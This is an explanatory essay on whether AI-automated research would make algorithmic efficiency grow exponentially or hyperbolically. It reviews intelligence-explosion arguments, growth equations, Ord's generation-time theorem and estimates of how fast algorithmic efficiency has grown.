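# Would automated AI research make algorithmic efficiency grow hyperbolically or only exponentially?

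## The intelligence explosion argument and the question it leaves open

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build AI systems that are better at AI research, so that progress speeds up with every round. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time philosophers and futurists discussed it with very little data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and economists have begun to estimate how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. The dispute is over whether the resulting growth would accelerate with no outside push, hold a steady pace or slow down.

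### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form. (Many authors date the paper to 1965.) It takes up three sentences, and as numbered premises it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
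2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. The same goes for each of those better machines, so every generation could design a better successor.
5. Conclusion: there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good left premise 4 unstated. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made it explicit, and in doing so found the argument's weak spot. If all four premises hold, there will be a series of machines, each better than the one before, but the premises don't determine how much better each machine is or how long it takes to build.

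Chalmers gives the example of a 10 percent gain that leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, as Good requires, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Longer build times can also prevent an explosion. Suppose each machine is always 10 percent better than its designer but takes twice as long to build as the last one did, starting from one year. After ten generations, more than a thousand years have passed and the machines are 2.6 times as good as at the start. Good's premises are equally consistent with an explosion. Chalmers quotes a 1996 passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

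Good's argument therefore also needs the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Chalmers finds it somewhat plausible. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, was enough to separate inventing the computer from inventing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, convincingly replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Chalmers grants that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his conclusion.

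Another difficulty, which Chalmers also noticed, is that intelligence has no natural unit. If the argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on some other scale, such as a logarithmic one, so "10 percent more intelligent" means little until someone specifies what to measure. Yudkowsky later recast Good's claim as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", or how much further ability a system gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. Economists know how to analyze such rates of return if they have a quantity to work with.

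### From intelligence to algorithmic efficiency

Much of the recent work uses a quantity called algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If algorithmic efficiency triples, developers need a third of the compute to reach the same capability.

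In AI research, "compute" means both computation and the chips that supply it. A team with an idea for a better training method usually tests it on small models first, which takes experimental compute. If the idea holds up, the team uses it in a full-sized training run, which takes training compute and can last three months or more at the frontier. Running the finished model takes inference compute, whether it is answering customers or doing automated research. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among these uses.

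Better algorithms let the same training compute produce a more capable model, and some improvements also let the same inference compute run more copies of the model. More capable or more numerous AI researchers then find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this path from algorithms to capabilities and back the core feedback loop.

The automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of research work. That is enough for 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that the first such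 systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

The debate has narrowed to software in response to an objection about hardware. Skeptics of an intelligence explosion used to argue that however clever the AI, somebody still has to build the chip factories, which takes years. Eth and Davidson accept this and ask what happens if hardware does not improve at all. Better software needs no new factory, so a company can put a better model to work on research almost as soon as it exists. If progress still accelerates, they call the result a software intelligence explosion. They expect hardware to keep growing, which would make an explosion more likely than their analysis suggests, but they hold it fixed because any acceleration must then come from the feedback. They also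 study this case because most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware, which would not detect fast progress on existing chips.

### Four outcomes behind one word

Eth and Davidson explain the possible dynamics with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, at which point the same hardware can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling takes. If the number triples each time (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the number exactly doubles each time, every doubling takes two months, which is exponential growth. If it grows by half each time (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the start. Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, including the explosive one.

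People use "explosion" for at least four different outcomes. The numbers in the last column below are made up and show only the pattern. They start from the six-month doubling time that Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025.

| Outcome | What happens to the growth rate | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One-time speed-up | Jumps when AI takes over the research, then drifts back down | 6, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
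| Faster but steady exponential | Jumps and stays at the new level | 6, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Temporary acceleration | Rises over several doublings, then falls | 6, 4, 3, 2.3, 3.5, 5 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Keeps rising as AI improves, with no growth in human staff or compute | 6, 4, 3, 2.3, 1.7, 1.3 |

The temporary and the self-sustaining acceleration have the same first four entries, so an observer of those doublings could not tell them apart from the speed of progress alone. The observer would have to know why progress was accelerating. Chan and colleagues accept that even a self-sustaining acceleration must end, because computation has physical limits. It goes further than a temporary one before it ends.

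A falling growth rate can still produce a large change. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35 percent longer than the last. Progress slows from the start, but AI software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

These differences are easy to miss because researchers define "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues use the term for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which no physical process can do. A temporary acceleration that packed a decade of progress into one year would meet only the first definition.

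The term "recursive self-improvement" is even more ambiguous. In July 2026, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sorted its uses. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from AI to better AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Favaro and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, use it to mean that AI improves itself without human involvement. A claim that recursive self-improvement has begun can therefore be true, false or premature, depending on what the speaker means. Technical papers also use terms inconsistently. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own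 answer to one that conducts AI research. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traced the terms back to Good and found that most never caught on beyond the publication that coined them. The useful term is "self-sustaining acceleration", which Cunningham and colleagues adopted to avoid this confusion. It requires neither full automation nor growth that reaches infinity.

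A forecast of steady exponential growth also has to explain what would sustain it, either inputs that keep growing or feedback from AI that happens to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. AI progress has been roughly exponential for years, but research staffs and compute grew quickly throughout. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies now deploy more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. Evidence from semiconductors suggests that progress depended on this kind of growth. Thorstad cites the finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving on schedule only because the industry kept adding labor and capital. If AI research staffs and compute stopped growing and AI didn't help with the research, we would ordinarily expect progress to slow. For growth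 to stay exponential on flat inputs, AI's contribution would have to rise at exactly the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson consider this coincidence very unlikely unless governments deliberately steer toward it.

### The dispute over the growth premise

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level, but he argues that nobody has justified the growth rates that an intelligence explosion assumes. He compares finding ideas to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. For each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, US regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can stall the process, physical limits close off some routes, and exponential growth in computing power has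 so far produced only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings. Fast growth also tends to stop, as with world population, which a well-known model from 1960 extrapolated to infinity by 2026.

The best reply starts from one of Thorstad's own footnotes, where he says that diminishing productivity concerns what *fixed* research inputs achieve. In the feedback loop the inputs grow, because every improvement in AI adds to the research effort behind the next one. The fact that ideas get harder to find therefore doesn't by itself settle whether growth will explode. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last, and growth still explodes because the number of researchers doubles in the meantime. Whether real AI research behaves this way is an empirical question, and they argue from historical data that it probably does. The point about chess ratings is also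 weaker than it looks, because the scale is logarithmic, so a steady gain in rating multiplies the odds of winning by a constant factor. However, the reply doesn't address Thorstad's bottlenecks or his demand for evidence that fast growth would last. He is denying that growth would continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so an acceleration that ran for a few years and then faded would be consistent with most of his paper.

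Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers known for their work at the forecasting group Epoch AI, also stress bottlenecks, and their objection is the most important one for the software-only case. If nine-tenths of a job can go arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth cannot go any faster, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. Experiments that need scarce compute are the obvious candidate for the slow part. But Eth and Davidson think a software intelligence explosion is plausible, and the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, takes the possibility seriously enough to plan around it.

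The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues is the broadest statement of the argument so far. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They see a "coherent pathway" to a software-driven explosion, which they call possible but uncertain, and they examine what could stop it. They find the evidence on diminishing returns favorable, though it comes from limited data and stylized models. If returns stayed at the historical estimates and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They call the evidence on whether compute would limit progress mixed. They think data is less of a constraint in fields like coding, where a machine can check its own answers, than in fields like biology, which depend on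 slow and costly experiments. They have only indirect evidence about tasks that resist automation, and no direct evidence about slow steps such as long training runs.

The tenfold figure holds only if the obstacles the authors know least about are absent. They acknowledge this, and add that AI's productivity gains had not yet reached the level an explosion would need, though newer systems were probably getting close. Eth and Davidson are among the 22 authors, so the paper is evidence of how widely their view has spread but not an independent check on it.

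## Exponential, super-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Forecasts like that tenfold speed-up come from equations that relate how fast AI improves to how good it already is. The most common of them fits on one line. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt for the rate at which it rises. Then

dA/dt = k × A^p

where the constant k sets the overall pace and p is the feedback exponent. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement. If p is 2, doubling A quadruples it. In models of research, p depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and on how much parallel work overlaps.

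### Below, at and above one

Solving the equation means adding up the time that each small gain in A takes. If A starts at 1 and p is anything other than 1, the answer is

A(t) = [1 − (p − 1) × k × t]^(−1/(p − 1))

When p is below 1, the quantity in brackets grows steadily and A rises as a power of time, which is slower than any exponential. When p is above 1, the quantity in brackets shrinks and reaches zero at time 1/((p − 1)k). A equals one divided by a power of that quantity, so it passes every finite number before that time. This is hyperbolic growth, and its graph has a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve approaches but never crosses. When p equals 1, the formula would divide by zero, and the solution is the ordinary exponential.

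| Feedback exponent p | A after time t (k = 1) | Length of each doubling | Vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 2 times the last | None |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.41 times the last | None |
| 1 | e^t | Same as the last | None |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 0.71 times the last | At t = 2 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | Half the last | At t = 1 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. When p is above 1, that ratio is below 1, so even infinitely many doublings take a finite total time, and the growth curve has a vertical asymptote at the end of it. In the explosive version of Eth and Davidson's toy model, the ratio is 0.75, the feedback exponent is about 1.4, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

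The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that growth still has an asymptote when p is only slightly above 1, but it lies further in the future. With k = 1 and p = 1.01, it lies at time 100. By time 5, the exponential has grown 148-fold and the hyperbola 169-fold. With noisy measurements, an observer would struggle to tell the two apart, although only the hyperbola reaches infinity in finite time.

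### Computers that speed up computer research

The standard illustration goes back to Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), and the philosopher Toby Ord retells it in simplified form in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In it, computers double in speed every two years because people do research on chips. If AI takes over that research and runs on the chips it improves, each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. Infinitely many doublings then finish by the end of year four, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 passage. Doubling times that halve with each doubling correspond to a feedback exponent of 2.

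In Solomonoff's own model, the cost of computing halves every four years at first, and the halving time drops to two years once the artificial research community is as large as the human one. He also included a budget for buying machines. If one year's spending buys, at the starting price, as much capacity as the whole human community of computer scientists, the equations reach infinity in about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the later growth comes from the feedback.

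Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that people add to knowledge at a steady rate, that computers add to it in proportion to their speed, and that each unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. While computers contribute little, their speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Once they contribute as much as people, speed goes to infinity in the model after exactly one more of the original doubling times, so anyone extrapolating the long exponential trend would have very little warning.

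Moravec thought the multiplying assumption was surely too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He found that if speed is proportional to knowledge, growth is only exponential. If the number of computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge and the asymptote returns. Both analyses were about hardware, but the same mathematics applies to software, with better algorithms in place of faster chips.

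### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

In a paper from August 2026, Ord asks whether the results depend on using a power of A. Economists use powers because they are convenient and flexible. Ord instead uses an arbitrary function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). A small gain then takes a time equal to the size of the gain divided by f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. If this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, A has a vertical asymptote. He also requires f(A) to stay positive, since otherwise growth would stop.

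For a power of A above 1, the integral always converges, so in the standard equation any growth faster than exponential is also hyperbolic. This doesn't hold for every equation. Ord's counterexample is a rate of improvement proportional to A × log A. The logarithm rises without limit, so the percentage growth rate does too, and growth is super-exponential. But the doubling times shrink only roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That series adds up to infinity, so A doesn't become infinite in a finite time and growth isn't hyperbolic.

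The result is a double exponential, in which the number of doublings grows exponentially. Starting from 2, with k = 1, A is about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. A never becomes infinite.

A log A is a fragile forecast. Squaring the logarithm brings the asymptote back, and if each improvement also makes the next one slightly harder to find, growth eventually falls below exponential. Ord describes one case in which the equation would hold. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number because they learn from one another, then progress is proportional to A log A. He concedes that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily break this relationship, and that the case alone would be little more than an interesting footnote.

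Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had already preferred A log A because infinite knowledge is hard to explain in a finite world. That is a good reason to doubt that any asymptote is literally true, but hyperbolic growth that hits a limit also avoids infinity, so it is a poor reason to choose this particular equation.

### The time it takes to go around the loop

Ord's argument about time is more important. The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can speed up further research. Each round of this loop, from AI research to better AI researchers, can take months.

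Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time. Suppose A increases by A squared per unit of time, starting from 1. If growth is continuous, A becomes infinite at time 1. If each generation takes one unit of time, A is only 2 at time 1, and it then goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, which is roughly a double exponential. No rule for the size of the gains can make A infinite here, because only finitely many generations have passed by any given date and each one adds a finite amount. Ord gets the same result from a continuous equation in which the rate of progress depends on how good AI was some fixed time ago, so the result doesn't depend on AI arriving in distinct generations.

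An asymptote therefore requires the generation time itself to shrink towards zero. Ord's singularity theorem gives the exact requirement. A goes to infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- The gains in A add up to an infinite total. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

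Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on satisfy the Zeno condition, since they add up to 1. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also approach zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite.

A shrinking *doubling* time is not enough to make growth hyperbolic. Suppose every generation takes 30 days, and the first multiplies efficiency by a thousand, the next by a million and the next by a trillion. The average doubling time falls from 3 days to 1.5 and then to 0.75. After a year there have been only twelve generations, so efficiency is enormous but still finite.

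Ord illustrates how sharp the threshold is with two extreme cases. There is no asymptote if generation times shrink as 1/n, where n counts the generations, even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. But there is an asymptote if generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to A.

The same pair shows that a process with an asymptote can be far slower than one without, over any range that matters in practice. If A starts at 1, the case without an asymptote reaches a number more than 600 digits long after four generations, which take about two units of time. In the case with an asymptote, A has gained only about 415 by time 99, even though it becomes infinite before time 101. The theorem classifies curves by their eventual behavior, which indicates little about their speed before then.

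### A floor on generation time

Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can already rewrite its own scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) in seconds, but the gains from this probably run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Improving pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades.

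Solomonoff's example shows the effect of a floor because each generation in it is one doubling. The table below assumes that every generation still exactly doubles efficiency and counts only completed doublings.

| Shortest possible generation | Months per generation | Growth after 4 years | Growth after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months (no speed-up) | 24, 24, 24 ... | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| 6 months | 24, 12, 6, 6, 6 ... | 16-fold | 64-fold |
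| 3 months | 24, 12, 6, 3, 3 ... | 32-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 month | 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 1 ... | 64-fold | 262,144-fold |
| No floor | 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 ... | Infinite | – |

Any floor on the generation time removes the asymptote, and growth eventually becomes exponential. It can still be extremely fast, with efficiency rising about 4,000-fold a year under a one-month floor. The floor has no effect until the generation time reaches it, so for the first 45 months, growth with a three-month floor is identical to growth with no floor.

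Training is the most obvious candidate for the floor. Eth and Davidson accept that long training runs would delay a software intelligence explosion, but they doubt this would prevent one. They point out that if algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company can make the next run three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. A two-month run would be followed by runs of 20 days, about a week and about two days, and an endless series of such runs would take 90 days in total. They add that competition would also favor shorter runs, since a model that takes months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. Some progress, such as better prompts or scaffolds, may need no retraining.

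The argument is convincing for the first few steps. A company that chose a two-month run when progress was slow could choose a shorter one when progress was fast. But an asymptote would require training times to keep shortening forever, and Eth and Davidson don't claim that they would. Ord expects training times to reach a fixed limit, based on a judgment about engineering. His theorem doesn't determine whether that limit is two months or two hours. As the table shows, that difference matters far more to people living through the process than whether the curve has an asymptote.

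The table's steady exponential also depends on each generation only doubling efficiency. Once the floor holds, the researchers keep getting faster while the generations stay the same length, so more research goes into each one. Suppose none of that extra work is wasted and a doubling always needs the same amount of work. With a three-month floor, efficiency is 16 times its starting level after 45 months, 64 times three months later, and about 16,000 times three months after that. The next generation would contain more than two thousand doublings, which no physical system could deliver. In this case the floor removes the asymptote but hardly restrains growth. The shape of the curve still depends on the returns to research. If ideas get harder to find quickly enough, the extra work might not produce even one doubling per generation, and growth would slow down.

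### Why nobody expects infinity

A curve that goes to infinity isn't necessarily a reason to reject the model, because the people who build these models don't believe in that part of the curve. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009), a survey of such models, lists infinite progress in finite time among the meanings of "singularity", though Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes it. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations are no longer valid. For the 11-year case, he predicted a growth factor of at least 100.

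Some economists go further and reject any equation whose solution becomes infinite. Sandberg describes one paper that calls a model of knowledge "plausible" only if knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite future date and was never zero at a finite past date. Among power laws, only the exponential meets both conditions. Sandberg rightly objects that there is no reason to require such an abstract model to hold for all time. An exponential model would fail that requirement too, since bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially for only a few hours before they run out of food.

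World population is the best-known example of growth that followed a hyperbola for a while. The economist Michael Kremer modeled population growth over a million years by assuming that more people produce more new technology and that better technology feeds more people. In his model, the number of people added each year is proportional to the square of the population, which is a feedback exponent of 2. Population growth departed from the hyperbola in the 1970s. Until then the growth rate did rise, and an exponential fitted to the earlier centuries would have missed that rise.

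A hyperbola is a good model over a limited range if it predicts that range better than an equally simple curve. Ord adds that the range can be short in time and still very wide in capability. With a feedback exponent of 2 and an asymptote one year away, A reaches 10 times its starting level after about 11 months and 1,000 times its starting level about nine hours before the asymptote. If growth stopped there, the model would be wrong about the last nine hours and all higher levels, but right about the rest of the year. So the fact that growth can't be infinite is a weak argument against an explosion, and skeptics need a reason to expect the limit to come early.

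### How the fast phase ends

Ord describes an explosion in phases. At first, people do nearly all the research, and efficiency grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, the loop gets shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential. The generation time then approaches its floor and the growth rate levels off, so growth is exponential again, but much faster than at first. Later, efficiency nears a ceiling and the curve flattens.

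For the final phase he uses the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. The proportional growth rate is k × (1 − A/K). At one percent of the ceiling, growth is only one percent slower than it would be without a ceiling, and at half the ceiling it is half as fast. The ceiling therefore has little visible effect on growth until A is fairly close to it.

The ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible neural network might fall well short of the best possible algorithm for the same chips. Training data leaves out much of what people know but never write down. The first systems to start the process might have flaws that stall it early. If the ceiling is low, efficiency could reach it before the generation time reaches its floor, and the fast exponential phase would never happen. Ord doesn't try to estimate either limit, so his phases describe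 a possible order of events, without dates or sizes.

Ord's main conclusion is that growth towards an asymptote is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, and that we should expect super-exponential growth without an asymptote whenever gains per generation rise fast enough but generation times can't fall to zero. The mathematics supports this. As Ord makes clear, growth that isn't hyperbolic isn't necessarily exponential. He gives the example of a capability measure that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would have no asymptote, but it would rise about 310-fold in a year, compared with about threefold at a steady 10 percent a month.

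AI progress could be dangerous even if its growth curve kept the same shape. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, a decade of ordinary progress would happen every year. Ord also doubts that anyone could tell from a limited period of data which kind of curve AI progress is following.

### Efficiency and intelligence

Ord points out that A measures efficiency in the economic models of AI research, so these models describe an efficiency explosion, or more exactly an explosion in the amount of labor available. An *intelligence* explosion still has to be modeled, because a million copies of a competent researcher would make a large workforce without any copy being smarter than the original.

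Ord treats the efficiency model as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would presumably choose the most effective mix. Efficiency has a natural unit, whereas any attempt to model intelligence directly is subject to Chalmers's problem of scales. Ord makes some progress on that problem. Whether growth counts as exponential depends on the scale, since an exponential becomes a straight line when you take its logarithm. But an asymptote remains, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm.

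A measure can go to infinity only if it has no upper limit. Suppose a system becomes more and more reliable until it never makes a mistake. The average time between its failures goes to infinity, while its score on a test of the same tasks reaches 100 percent. Such a system is possible, and it may still be poor at everything the test left out. Ord thinks efficiency could behave in a similar way. Much recent progress has come from training on problems where a computer can check the answer, and he isn't convinced that even unlimited computation would make current methods work where no such check exists. If it wouldn't, AI could still be worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work after an efficiency explosion.

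## What algorithmic efficiency is and how fast it has grown

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, although it appears in growth equations as a known number. They estimate how much compute went into training a model, test what the model can do, and attribute to algorithms any improvement that the extra compute doesn't explain. Economists infer technological progress in the same way, as the part of economic growth that extra labor and capital don't explain.

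A number calculated like this is a residual. It includes the effect of everything that lowers the compute needed for a given capability, such as a new network design, cleaner training data or better settings, along with any error in measuring compute and capability.

### A worked example

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. (Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.) GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assume that

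C = k × ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they need models that differ in compute and in little else, so they use families that a developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Three families of Meta's Llama models give an average k of 0.168.

Capability at the frontier has risen by about 0.55 a year. Suppose two frontier models were released a year apart, and the newer one used 4.5 times as much training compute.

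1. The natural logarithm of 4.5 is about 1.5, and 1.5 × 0.168 is 0.25, so compute explains 0.25 of the 0.55.
2. The other 0.30 is the residual.
3. Getting 0.30 from compute alone would take e^(0.30/0.168), or about six times as much compute.

Algorithmic efficiency therefore rose about sixfold in the year, the paper's central estimate. *Effective compute*, the compute that the older methods would have needed to match the new model, grew by the product of the two factors, or about 27-fold.

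The result depends heavily on k. The three Llama families give values between 0.12 and 0.20. The same two models imply a 3.5-fold rise in efficiency if k is 0.20 and a 22-fold rise if it is 0.12. A lower k raises the estimate in two ways, because compute then explains less of the improvement and each unit of the remainder equates to more compute. Ho and colleagues don't know why the newest family gives such a low value, and they report a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

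### How fast efficiency has grown

The most commonly quoted estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of a text, on Wikipedia articles and another standard collection. They then fitted an equation in which model size and training data both become more effective at a constant rate each year, and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. The estimate covers only pretraining, not later stages such as fine-tuning.

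Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated about 3.5-fold in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using METR's measurements of the length of software task that AI agents can complete half the time. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as an estimate for the entire stack, meaning all stages of training together. Anson Ho, the first author of both Epoch papers, surveyed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess for the entire stack is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though he adds that his answer might change from one day to the next.

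Experiments give lower estimates. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained old and new network designs and extrapolated the comparison to frontier scale, which gave growth of 2.1-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found growth of 1.57-fold a year in small models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate that the cost of running models falls 3.2-fold a year.

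| Source | What it measures | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models, 2019–2025, tested on easy benchmarks | 1.57x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at frontier scale, 2012–2023, known innovations only | 2.1x |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Compute to match GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 (a 700-fold fall) | About 2.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining compute for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | About 3x |
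| Tadepalli | Inference compute for a fixed score on science questions, 2024–2025 | 3.2x (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Entire stack, from task lengths | 3.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a fixed benchmark capability | 6x (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI essay | Entire stack, Ho's best guess | 10x (2 to 50) |

Some of this spread comes from measuring different things. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Estimates limited to pretraining omit this gain. The choice of test also affects the estimates, because developers prepare their models for popular benchmarks. Efficiency measured on those benchmarks can therefore rise faster than efficiency at predicting ordinary text, and perhaps faster than efficiency at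 useful work.

The choice of models has a similar effect. The sixfold estimate is based on the most capable models at each date. The same paper's estimate rises to ninefold when it is based on the models with the best algorithms for their size. A simpler method picks one level of capability and tracks the model that reaches it with the least compute, but few models are available for any one level, and the Epoch AI essay mentions a result of 30,000-fold a year.

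Ho's 2024 paper assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. But some are ahead, and if they also train the largest models, the calculation can't separate the effect of their methods from the effect of their compute. Ho reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate, and calls this argument potentially devastating.

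Ho still thinks "several times a year" is a fair summary, and a direct comparison supports him. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year. There is good evidence that growth is rapid but poor evidence for any particular rate, so a forecast that relies on the difference between threefold and tenfold has little support.

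### Training efficiency and inference efficiency

Automated researchers run on inference compute. If a company's stock of chips is fixed, better algorithms let it run more researchers only if each one needs less compute. Tadepalli therefore argues that inference efficiency is the relevant quantity for the feedback loop, whereas Eth and Davidson's estimates use pretraining efficiency.

His main figure, 3.2-fold, comes from the prices of open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can host. It measures how much cheaper it became to reach a fixed score on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The figure is rough because the data cover only April 2024 to November 2025, and competition among hosts can also lower prices.

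Training efficiency and inference efficiency can also move in opposite directions. Reasoning models get more capability out of a given amount of pretraining but use far more compute per answer. Conversely, according to Patel and Han, developers train frontier models up to 100 times longer than would be optimal for training alone, because this produces a smaller model that needs less compute to run. An estimate based on training compute would show this as a loss of efficiency, even though the same chips could then run more automated researchers.

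### Gains that depend on scale

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models are not that different in design. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of such gains by rebuilding older methods and measuring how much each improvement raised efficiency.

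They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one component and see how much worse the result is. Their baseline was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They varied components such as the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network during training) and the way the network represents word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference in the compute needed.

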